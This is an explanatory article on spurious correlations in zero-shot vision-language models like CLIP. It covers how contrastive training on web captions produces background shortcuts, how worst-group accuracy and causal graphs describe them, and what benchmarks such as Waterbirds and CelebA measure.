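# Spurious correlations in zero-shot models and whether causal inference can remove them

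## What a spurious correlation is and how a zero-shot model classifies

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but can weaken or reverse elsewhere. In the standard example, a model that classifies birds as "waterbird" or "landbird" labels a gull standing among trees a "landbird". Most of its training photographs showed gulls against water and landbirds, such as finches and woodpeckers, among trees, so the background usually predicted the type of bird, but in this photograph it does not. A model that relies on such an association is using a shortcut.

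The gull's bill and body shape are core features, which define the class for the task. The trees and the water are spurious features, which appear with a class but don't define it.

Much of the research on shortcuts concerns models trained on labelled examples of the task. Zero-shot classification uses no such examples. The user describes the classes in words, and the model chooses among them. This is convenient, but it removes the stage at which someone could correct the model for the task. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) points out that any biases the model already has then reach the user directly.

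### From a photograph to a class

The best-known zero-shot image model is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and a text encoder does the same for a sentence. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million images with their captions, so that an image and its own caption get similar embeddings and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. (Captions describe scenery as well as animals, which is one way backgrounds get in.)

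Classifying a photograph then takes four steps.

1. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird".
2. The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding.
3. The image encoder turns the photograph into an embedding of the same length.
4. The program computes how similar the image embedding is to each prompt embedding and returns the class with the highest similarity.

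The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Write $\phi_I$ for the image encoder, $\phi_T$ for the text encoder, $t_c$ for the prompt of class $c$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ for the set of classes. The whole classifier for an image $x$ is then

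$$f(x)=\arg\max_{c\in\mathcal{Y}}\ \text{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

The model can also convert the similarities into probabilities. It divides them by a constant called the temperature and applies a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The class with the highest similarity also gets the highest probability.

With only two classes the rule becomes simpler still, and it is easier to see where a shortcut enters. Scale all embeddings to length 1. The model answers "waterbird" exactly when

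$$\phi_I(x)\cdot\big(\phi_T(t_{\text{water}})-\phi_T(t_{\text{land}})\big)>0$$

The formula gives no extra weight to the bird, so anything in the picture that moves the image embedding along this direction affects the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gull's body contributes +0.03 and the trees contribute −0.05. The score is then −0.02 and the answer is "landbird". The same gull over a lake might score +0.08. Real embeddings don't split this neatly into a bird part and a background part.

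The wording of the prompts also matters. "Waterbird" contains "water", so the prompt's embedding may be closer to those of pictures of lakes. Sarridis and colleagues faced the same problem in a test where models sort cars into urban and country types against urban and country backgrounds. A prompt with the word "urban" would have named the spurious feature, so they used "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for urban cars and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for country cars. Researchers also often average the embeddings of several prompts for each class, which makes the result depend less on a single phrase.

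### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Measuring how much a model depends on the background requires pictures of birds against backgrounds where they are not usually found. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made such pictures by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forest. The resulting collection is called Waterbirds. In its training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

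A group is the set of all examples that share a class and a value of the spurious feature. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and a second two-valued spurious feature would make eight. The groups can be very uneven: of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, only 56 show a waterbird on land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. If $D_g$ is the set of test examples in group $g$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, then

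$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) reports some early figures for OpenAI's CLIP. The figures are now dated, but they make a good worked example.

| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds classified correctly | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds classified correctly | 90.5% | 99.1% |

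Take a collection in which 95% of waterbirds appear on water. Accuracy on waterbirds is then

$$0.95\times 88.3\%+0.05\times 70.1\%\approx 87.4\%$$

This respectable figure doesn't show that the model correctly classifies only 70.1% of waterbirds on land, which is its worst-group accuracy. Averaging over all four groups in the proportions of the Waterbirds training set gives an even higher accuracy, about 96%, because landbirds on land are by far the largest group.

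If the model stays the same but half the waterbirds in the collection appear on land, accuracy on waterbirds falls to 79.2%. If 95% of them do, it falls to 71.0%. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is applied to. In this case, only the mix of groups has changed.

Worst-group accuracy does not isolate the effect of the background. In the table, accuracy is slightly higher for landbirds on water (90.5%) than for waterbirds on water (88.3%), which would not be expected if the model used only the background. This CLIP model also leaned towards "landbird" in general, so the worst-group accuracy of 70.1% reflects both that tendency and the background. The drop in accuracy between backgrounds within a class is a cleaner measure because the kind of bird stays fixed. It is 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds. Ranasinghe and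 colleagues report this gap for the same reason.

Their procedure was also unusual. They used species names as prompts, added a third category called "background", and left out the regions of each image that best matched "background". They note that the results vary substantially with the choice of prompts, so the 70.1% is an estimate for one set of prompts. The direction of the effect seems reliable, since a CLIP-type model they trained on 12 million captioned images instead of 400 million correctly classified 80.2% of waterbirds on water and 48.1% on land.

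Models with task-specific training have the same weakness. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image network on Waterbirds in the standard way, by minimising the average error over all the training data. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

### The causal vocabulary

Pasting a bird onto a new background is a causal experiment, and the methods in later sections use terms from causal inference, only a few of which are needed here.

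A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model can be used to predict the effects of interventions and determine the truth or probability of counterfactual claims. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) describes the standard division of correlations, interventions and counterfactuals into three levels, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. For a label $Y$ and a background $A$, the levels look like this.

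- *Association*, $P(Y\mid A=a)$. Among photographs that happen to have a water background, what share show waterbirds? In a collection with as many waterbirds as landbirds and the 95% rule above, the answer is 95%.
- *Intervention*, $P(Y\mid do(A=a))$. Someone pastes a water background behind every bird in the collection, whatever its kind. What share are waterbirds now? The answer is 50%, because new scenery doesn't turn a finch into a gull.
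- *Counterfactual*, $P(Y_a\mid A=a',Y=y')$. This particular gull appeared in front of trees. What would its label have been if the background had been a lake? It would still be "waterbird".

The distance between 95% and 50% is the part of the association that does not come from the background's effect on the bird.

One can ask the same counterfactual question about the model's prediction instead of the true label, and the two questions are easy to confuse. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) distinguish them in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They write $X(z)$ for the input as it would have been if some variable $Z$ had taken the value $z$, with everything else unchanged. If $Z$ is the background, $X(\text{lake})$ and $X(\text{forest})$ are two pictures of the same gull. Both have the same true label, so if the predictions $f(X(\text{lake}))$ and $f(X(\text{forest}))$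 differ, the model depends on the background, which is irrelevant to the label.

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) defines a feature as non-spurious if adding it to an image that lacks it would change the image's true label. Water is spurious under this definition because adding it would not change the label.

An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera site. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives formal book reviews and informal tweets as an example of two environments. The task is the same in both, but the vocabulary, style and local biases differ.

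### Three ways to correlate without causing

A feature can correlate with a label it has no effect on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle*, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events correlate, one causes the other or both have a common cause. Data collection adds a possibility he didn't list, which is that the way someone picked the examples created the correlation. Grunenwald and colleagues accordingly distinguish three mechanisms behind shortcuts. In the graphs below, $Y$ is the label and $A$ is the spurious feature.

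**The label produces the feature.**

$$Y\rightarrow A$$

Gulls live near water, so the kind of bird influences the background. Waterbirds has the same structure because Sagawa and colleagues chose each image's background based on the kind of bird. Spurious correlations also occur in text. In one well-known dataset, models must judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and crowd workers wrote many of the sentences. Workers asked to write a contradiction often used words such as "never" or "nobody", so those words became a clue to the label.

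**A confounder produces both.**

$$Y\leftarrow U\rightarrow A$$

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, discuss a study of pneumonia detection from chest X-rays at three American hospitals. Technicians at each hospital place a small metal token in a slightly different spot in the corner of the field of view. The model learned to detect the token and used it to predict disease. The hospital $U$ influences the token's position and is correlated with how common pneumonia is among the patients, so the position helps predict pneumonia even though moving the token would not change whether a patient has it.

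**The sampling selects examples where the two agree.**

$$Y\rightarrow S\leftarrow A$$

Here $S$ records whether an example gets into the dataset. Suppose there are 2,000 photographs, 500 in each of the four groups, so that bird and background are unrelated. A picture editor keeps 95% of the photographs that show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and 5% of the rest. That leaves 475 waterbirds on water and 25 on land, so selection alone has produced a dataset in which 95% of waterbirds have water behind them. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will correlate in the data.

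Chance can also produce a correlation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists sampling noise among the origins of the problem. Correlations that arise by chance tend to fade as the dataset grows, but those produced by the other mechanisms don't. A million more X-rays from the same three hospitals would still show the link between token and disease.

All three graphs can produce the same 95%, so a table of how often bird and background occur together cannot show which graph is the right one. The graphs differ in what would break the correlation. A correlation due to confounding changes when the mix of sources changes, for instance when a model is used at a fourth hospital. One due to selection changes with the selection rule, as when a model trained on frequently reviewed films is used to rate all films. Veitch and colleagues stress that in both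 cases the correlation can change while the causal structure stays the same.

### Spurious for which task, and under which shifts

If the kind of bird influences its background, as in the graph $Y\rightarrow A$, it also influences its bill. The core feature and the spurious one then both have an arrow from $Y$, so that arrow alone doesn't explain why the background is spurious and the bill isn't.

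Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 used a causal definition. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to generalise to unseen data. The second most common, given in 104, was that the feature is irrelevant to the task. Some definitions conflict with the mechanisms above. The benchmark paper *Spawrious* (2023) counts a feature as non-causal only if it neither causes the class to appear nor is caused by it. Read strictly, this would exclude every feature that the label itself produces.

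Whether a feature is spurious depends partly on the task. If the task is to identify where a photograph of a gull in a forest was taken, the forest is the core feature and the gull is the distraction. Bell and Wang use the example of the tench, a fish that is one of the 1,000 classes in the image collection ImageNet. One picture in that class shows an angler proudly holding up the catch. Only the pixels of the fish are relevant to the label "tench", but a person asked what is going on would start with the angler. Veitch and colleagues also treat whether a dependence is spurious as a judgement specific to the problem. They note that using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's sentiment may or may not be reasonable, depending on the application.

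The other part is the set of changes one expects. No correlation survives every conceivable change in the data, so, as Bell and Wang observe, requiring features to generalise everywhere would make all correlations spurious. "Spurious" is therefore meaningful only once someone has specified which shifts matter, such as a move to another city, continent or hospital.

Using a spurious feature is not always a mistake. *Spawrious* notes that people use context too, and a bird feeder in a blurry picture is decent evidence for a hummingbird. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) considers the shortcut harmful when the feature is enough by itself to produce the label, as when a model labels a picture of an empty feeder "hummingbird".

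Some of these features are also part of what the label depends on. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates irrelevant features, such as a director's name in a film review, from features that are necessary for the prediction but not sufficient. The word "never" is a necessary feature when judging whether two sentences contradict each other. It doesn't settle the question alone, but a model that ignored it would misread many sentences. The paper found that removing necessary features from a model's representation significantly hurts performance.

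Finally, a feature can predict the label reliably without having any causal effect on it. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon influences both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between those two is confounded, which makes it spurious in the statistical sense. But the correlation is likely to hold for as long as the moon exists, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. The definition in the opening sentence depends on whether an association can weaken or reverse, so this one would not count as spurious for most purposes.

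Fever doesn't cause influenza, but doctors are right to consider it when diagnosing the illness. The probability of influenza given a fever can change between seasons even if the probability of a fever given influenza stays the same. Suppose that, in both winter and summer, 90% of people with influenza have a fever, as do 10% of people without influenza. If 20% of patients have influenza in winter, a patient with a fever has about a 69% chance of having it. If only 2% have it in summer, that chance is about 16%. Grunenwald and colleagues state a corresponding condition for their own method. They say that when the label causes the features, a predictive relationship can remain invariant across environments, provided that the class proportions also stay stable.

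## How training on web data puts shortcuts into a model

A CLIP-type model learns by matching web photographs to their captions, without labels for which birds are waterbirds. It learns to use backgrounds because they help with the matching.

### The contrastive loss

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ photographs with their captions. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of photograph $i$ and $v_i$ the embedding of its caption, both scaled to length 1, and let $\tau$ be the temperature. The training program adjusts the two encoders to reduce the contrastive loss:

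$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for photograph $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability it gives to the right photograph for caption $i$.

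The formula does not refer to objects or classes. Suppose a batch holds only two captions, "a herring gull" and "a woodpecker", and the photograph shows a gull on the sea. In this invented example, the bird's shape makes the photograph's similarity to the right caption 0.01 higher than to the other. At a temperature of 0.01, the model gives the right caption a probability of 73%. If the encoders also place "herring gull" close to pictures of water, the difference might grow to 0.03, which raises the probability to 95% and lowers the loss on this photograph from 0.31 to 0.05. The encoders can learn this association although the caption doesn't mention water, because most photographs of gulls show it.

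*SAGE* (2025) defines this as multimodal spurious bias: the model associates a background with the text for a class because so many of the matching photographs share it, even though the caption doesn't mention it. A caption that does mention the sea can help the model associate the water with the right word, but a single caption doesn't show which word goes with which part of the picture.

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the loss would favor even a meaningless feature if it helped match images to captions. They added identifiers to photographs and their captions, then used these pairs to fine-tune CLIP and to train a smaller model from scratch. Both models relied mainly on the identifiers and suppressed other content that the captions described. All the supervision for an image comes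 from its caption, so training tends to keep what the two share and can drop the rest. Identifiers are an extreme case, because they are much easier to match than any real background.

### What web captions teach

In real captions the correlations are weaker, but they still affect accuracy. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often pairs of words share a caption in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. Common words often occur together by chance, so they used pointwise mutual information, which corrects for that:

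$$\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

If "gull" appears in one caption per thousand and "sea" in one per hundred, we would expect both words in one caption per 100,000 by chance. If they actually appear together in 20 per 100,000, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\ln 20\approx 3$.

Qu and Xie generated pictures of 200,000 pairs, each made up of an ImageNet object and a companion, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could name the ImageNet object. Accuracy rose with the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), with a correlation of 0.97, and was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Their second experiment is more convincing, because generated pictures of unlikely pairs could be odd in other ways. They pasted a small picture of a companion at a random spot in real photographs, and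 found a correlation of 0.75 between PMI and accuracy and a gap of 10 points. A pasted picture may hide part of the main object, but likely and unlikely companions do that equally.

The association also makes models match images to captions that mention absent objects. Kim, Koepke and colleagues erased the frisbee from a photograph of dogs and filled the gap with plausible scenery (*Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, 2023). The captions that CLIP ranked highest for the edited picture still mentioned a frisbee.

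Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, searched ImageNet for such companions. A CLIP model with an older type of image encoder, ResNet-50, recognised the baby pacifier in every validation photograph that also showed a baby, but in only 30.8% of those without a baby. In the rest, it usually mistook the pacifier for a water bottle. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so these figures are rough. The same model's accuracy on can openers was 45 percentage points lower when the photograph didn't show a can.

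Some animals also appear on the web mostly against one background. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test set of animals against common and uncommon backgrounds. While building it, the team looked at the 100 closest matches for various animal names in LAION-5B, a larger collection. Among the usable photographs of polar bears, 17 had snow in the background and one had grass. But frequency does not explain everything, because the CLIP model they used recognised arctic foxes better on snow even though 23 of the fox photographs had snow and 26 had grass.

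Zero-shot classification uses no labelled data for training or validation, so the user gets these associations as they are. On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50 model that Yang and colleagues tested correctly classified 93.4% of landbirds on land but 44.9% of landbirds on water before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the labelled training set with the ordinary contrastive loss raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 77.1%, and from 34.0% to 89.7% for a larger CLIP model. Yang and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy was best on a validation set, which requires knowing the groups.

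### A theorem about one core and one spurious feature

Wang and colleagues proved that, under simplified conditions, contrastive training produces a model that fails when the background is misleading. Each example in their model has a label $y$, which is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and two features with Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions:

$$z_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal{N}(y,\sigma_c^2),\qquad z_{\text{spu}}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu a,\sigma_s^2)$$

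Here $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. For birds, $y$ is the kind of bird, $a$ is the kind of background, and $\mu$ is how strongly the background shows in the image. The photograph and the caption are both linear functions of the two features, plus noise. The encoders are also linear, and a simpler loss replaces the softmax. This loss is the average similarity of mismatched pairs minus that of matched pairs, plus a penalty on large weights.

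For this loss the solution has a simple form, which Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, had already worked out. Take an image whose features are $z$ and a text whose features are $z'$. Up to a constant factor, the trained encoders give the pair a similarity of about

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}C_{ij}\,z_i\,z'_j$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance in the training data between feature $i$ in images and feature $j$ in captions. If water in photographs varies together with "gull" in captions, that covariance is positive, and water raises the score for "gull" even when the prompt contains nothing about water.

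The theorem has four assumptions:

- The number of training examples $n$ is large, and the inputs have at least on the order of $n$ dimensions.
- The core feature varies more than the spurious one, so $\sigma_c>\sigma_s$.
- The spurious correlation is nearly perfect, with $p$ close to 1.
- The spurious feature is strong: $\mu\ge(\sigma_c^2+2)/2$, where the core feature has mean 1.

Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and define

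$$\kappa_1=\frac{\sigma_c^2+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_s^2}},\qquad \kappa_2=\frac{-2\mu p-\sigma_c^2}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_s^2}}$$

Then, with high probability,

$$\text{error}\ge 1-\Phi(\kappa_1)-o(1)\ \text{ where } a\ne y,\qquad \text{accuracy}\ge 1-\Phi(\kappa_2)-o(1)\ \text{ where } a=y$$

The $o(1)$ terms vanish as the training set grows.

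With $\sigma_c=1$, $\mu=2$, $\sigma_s=0.5$ and $p=0.95$, the strength condition holds because 2 is more than 1.5. The denominator is $\sqrt{4+2.8^2\times 0.25}=\sqrt{5.96}\approx 2.44$, so $\kappa_1=-0.8/2.44\approx-0.33$ and $\kappa_2=-4.8/2.44\approx-1.97$. In the large-sample limit, the model is right on at least 97.5% of examples whose background agrees with the label and wrong on at least 62.8% of those whose background disagrees. Examples whose background disagrees make up only 5% of the training data, so average accuracy on that data can look good.

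The proof does not quite match its own definitions. It gives the background a weight of $2\mu p-1$ where the definitions imply $\mu(2p-1)$, and it uses 1 instead of $\mu$ for the background's mean. Computing directly from the definitions, the model decides by the sign of

$$(1+\sigma_c^2)\,z_{\text{core}}+\mu(2p-1)\,z_{\text{spu}}$$

For a bird with $y=1$ on the wrong background, this score has mean $2-1.8\times 2=-1.6$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{4+1.8^2\times 0.25}\approx 2.19$. The error rate for such birds is about 77%, while accuracy on the right background is about 99.5%. These numbers still satisfy both bounds.

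The model assumes linear encoders and images with one core and one spurious feature, whereas real encoders are not linear and real images contain many features of both kinds. Its captions fully describe both features, while a web caption may be two words long. Its prompts contain no information about the background, but a real prompt might include the word "waterbird", which hints at water. The model also makes both features equally easy to extract, so it doesn't capture a network's preference for simple features.

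### What contrastive training changes

Xue and colleagues used the same kind of data and the same simplified loss to argue that contrastive training makes models *more* robust than supervised training. In their version, the background is only as strong as the core feature ($\mu=1$). With $\sigma_c=1$, the contrastive model correctly classifies 69% of examples with a misleading background, compared with at most a third for a supervised model.

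The two results are compatible. According to the score above, the contrastive model gets most misleading examples wrong once

$$\mu^2(2p-1)>1+\sigma_c^2$$

With $\sigma_c=1$ and $p=0.95$, this happens when $\mu$ exceeds about 1.49. Xue and colleagues assume a background below that value and Wang and colleagues assume one above it, so they disagree about how strong backgrounds are in practice. The theorem of Wang and colleagues doesn't include a supervised model, so they rely on experiments to show that contrastive training is no better than supervised training.

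Xue and colleagues identify two reasons for the advantage. One is that the loss pushes apart a photograph and the caption of a different photograph, even if both show cows. Grass looks much the same in every picture, so it barely helps to tell two cow photographs apart, whereas the colour and build of the cow do help. This is why the variance $\sigma_c^2$ adds to the weight of the core feature. A supervised model doesn't have to tell cows apart, and it relies more on the grass because grass varies less.

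The other reason is that captions let a model learn about one class from pictures of another. If most pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves, a supervised model learns that trees are green. But if a photograph of a wolf has bare trees in the background and the caption mentions them, a contrastive model can learn that trees aren't always green.

Both mechanisms need informative captions. In the first setting, if captions only name "cow" and "grass" without describing the particular cow, Xue and colleagues' formula gives an accuracy of about 50% on misleading examples, instead of 69%. In the second, captions that are merely class labels do not improve robustness. In experiments on two collections of captioned photographs, replacing the captions with labels made the models less robust, and so did removing the comparisons within a class. However, some of those models were small networks on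 top of frozen encoders, so the size of the effect in a full CLIP model is uncertain.

### The ColoredCOCO experiment

Wang and colleagues tested their claim on ColoredCOCO, which has nine object classes on coloured backgrounds. In training, 80% of each class's images have that class's own background colour, and the rest have one of ten other colours. In the changed test set, each class appears on the colours associated with the other eight classes.

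Researchers fine-tuned CLIP models with the contrastive loss, once with captions that named only the object and once with captions that also named the background colour. For comparison, they trained the same image encoders with ordinary supervision.

| Image encoder | Training on ColoredCOCO | Accuracy, same colours | Accuracy, changed colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (zero-shot) | 69.7% | 68.3% |
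| ResNet-50 | Contrastive, object named | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive, object and colour named | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Contrastive, object named | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Contrastive, object and colour named | 97.1% | 1.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Most of the fine-tuned models scored far below the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes, because they classified by colour, which indicated the wrong class. Naming the colour in the caption didn't help, and for ViT-B/16 it removed the only sizeable advantage of contrastive training.

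Before fine-tuning (the zero-shot rows), the models lost less than two points when the colours changed, presumably because web data doesn't pair these objects with these colours. A later training stage can therefore introduce a shortcut as well as correct one.

Xue and colleagues would also predict this failure. A caption such as "a photo of a dog" is just a label in a sentence, and adding the background colour still doesn't describe the dog. ColoredCOCO therefore shows that the contrastive loss gives little protection against shortcuts when captions are poor, but not whether it gives more when they are rich.

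To rule out errors by the text encoder as the explanation, Wang and colleagues built a set of coloured digits and replaced each caption with an exact code for the digit and the colour. With two classes, they made the digit agree with the label 75% of the time and the colour 90% of the time, then reversed the link between colour and label in the test. Accuracy was 16.4% with the contrastive method and 17.1% with supervision. The two methods also had similar results in most of the other settings. But Wang and colleagues point out that with perfect captions, the contrastive objective turns into two classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour. This is nearly supervised training, so the comparison is less informative than it looks.

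Yang and colleagues' results on Waterbirds suggest that it is too strong to claim in general that the contrastive loss offers no extra robustness. Contrastive fine-tuning, with captions that were only labels in templates, reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% with ResNet-50 and 89.7% with the larger model, against 54.4% and 58.1% for standard supervised training. But Yang and colleagues froze both encoders and trained only the final projection layers, which may have preserved what the models had already learned about birds. They also selected models by worst-group accuracy, while Wang and colleagues selected them by accuracy on the familiar colours, which favours the shortcut.

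### Why networks prefer simple features

A shortcut requires a correlation in the data, but the correlation alone doesn't determine whether a network will use it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity, how well it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily the network can extract it. In a picture of a bird on water, the water is more available than the bird's bill because it fills half the picture and is recognisable from almost any patch, while the bill takes up a few pixels and has to be recognised by its shape. The paper varied the two properties independently and found that a network may rely on the more available feature even when the other predicts the label better.

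The paper also proved that this bias is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), but not in a linear network. Wang and colleagues' theorem is about linear encoders, so it may understate how readily a real network learns shortcuts.

Learning a shortcut first weakens the training signal for other features. In the example with the gull and the woodpecker, the strength of the signal is proportional to 1 minus the probability of the right caption. This is 0.27 before the model uses the water and 0.05 afterwards, so less than a fifth of the signal remains for learning about the bill. Researchers call this gradient starvation (*Gradient Starvation*, 2020). Large batches should soften the effect, since a batch of thousands will contain several seaside photographs, which the model can't tell apart by the water alone.

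Availability and predictivity are hard to separate outside controlled experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability during training and found that it rose when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the label. On Waterbirds, the network learned one shortcut faster than the true label and another more slowly.

### The disputed case of hair colour

CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, contains a well-known correlation between gender and hair colour. Blond men make up 0.85% of its training images, 1,387 out of 162,000. *Gradient Starvation* reports that a network trained on it in the standard way does well on average but fails on blond men. Yang and colleagues expected CLIP to have the same weakness, but found that its accuracy did not drop for this group. They left CelebA out of their experiments and published no figures for it.

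One explanation may be that the 0.85% describes CelebA, while CLIP learned from the web, where captions may mention blond hair on men often enough for a model to tie the word to the hair. Another possible explanation is that gender is hard to extract, though this can't fully explain the result because supervised networks do learn this shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls gender arguably the most complex spurious feature among its datasets, since a model must weigh many facial details to infer it, and expects weaker shortcuts as a result.

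Later papers mostly assume that CLIP has learned the link between gender and hair colour. *SegDebias* (2025) cites earlier studies in which CLIP relied on gendered facial features, such as the eyes or nose, to predict hair colour. *FairerCLIP* (2024) tests two CLIP models for spurious correlation on CelebA and reports narrowing the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) splits CLIP's embeddings into nameable concepts and finds that "blondes" is significantly associated with the gender a CLIP-based classifier predicts.

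None of this directly refutes Yang and colleagues. A gap between average and worst-group accuracy need not come from blond men, and CelebA's labels are known to be unreliable. The classifier in the last of these papers predicts gender, so it tests the link in the opposite direction. CLIP probably associates blond hair with women, but whether this makes it less accurate on blond men seems to depend on the model and the prompts.

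## What the image benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for shortcuts compare a model's accuracy on images where the spurious feature fits the class with its accuracy on images where it doesn't. The difference measures how much the model relies on the shortcut only if the two sets of images are otherwise alike. Researchers can make them alike by building the images themselves. Photographs are more realistic, but a photograph of a polar bear on grass may differ from one of a polar bear on snow in more than the background.

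| Benchmark | Classes | Spurious feature | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds, landbirds | Background | Birds pasted onto scenery |
| UrbanCars | Urban cars, country cars | Background and a second object | Cars and objects pasted onto scenery |
| CelebA | Blond hair, dark hair | Gender | Photographs of celebrities |
| Spawrious | Four dog breeds | Background | Output of an image generator |
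| CounterAnimal | 45 animals | Background | Wildlife photographs |
| COVAR | 33 animals and objects | Background, size, viewpoint and others | Photographs altered by AI |

### Pasted images

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from CUB, a collection of bird photographs with an outline of every bird. They labeled seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on water and half on land, which provides enough images of the groups that are rare in training to estimate accuracy on them reliably.

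A zero-shot model never trains on Waterbirds, so the 95% has no effect on it. It does badly on the rare groups only if it learned a similar association from the web or if the prompts suggest one. The prompts seem to matter a great deal. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared each image with the names of individual bird species, then sorted the best match into land or sea birds. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.9% for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder, whereas Yang and colleagues had measured 44.9% for the same type of model. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports an accuracy of 34.6% for landbirds on water with another CLIP model and takes this as confirmation that the model relies on the background, but some of the effect may come from the wording of the prompts.

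Each UrbanCars image shows an urban or country car with two spurious features, a second object (such as a fire hydrant for urban cars or a cow for country cars) and an urban or rural background. Testers can change one feature without changing the other. In the same paper's tests, one CLIP model classified 79.6% of cars correctly when both features matched the type of car. Accuracy fell to 75.2% when only the second object didn't match and to 36.4% when only the background didn't match.

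The 36.4% accuracy is also stronger evidence than a drop of the same size would be in a task with many classes. Guessing between two classes gives about 50% accuracy, and images that are merely hard push accuracy towards that level but not well below it.

### Portraits and generated images

CelebA contains ordinary portraits rather than pasted images. Sagawa and colleagues used its existing labels for hair colour and gender, and note that they couldn't produce more examples of the rare groups, as they could for Waterbirds. A network with standard training reached an average accuracy of 94.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. But portraits of blond men and blond women may differ in more than gender. For instance, men's hair is often shorter, so less of it is visible.

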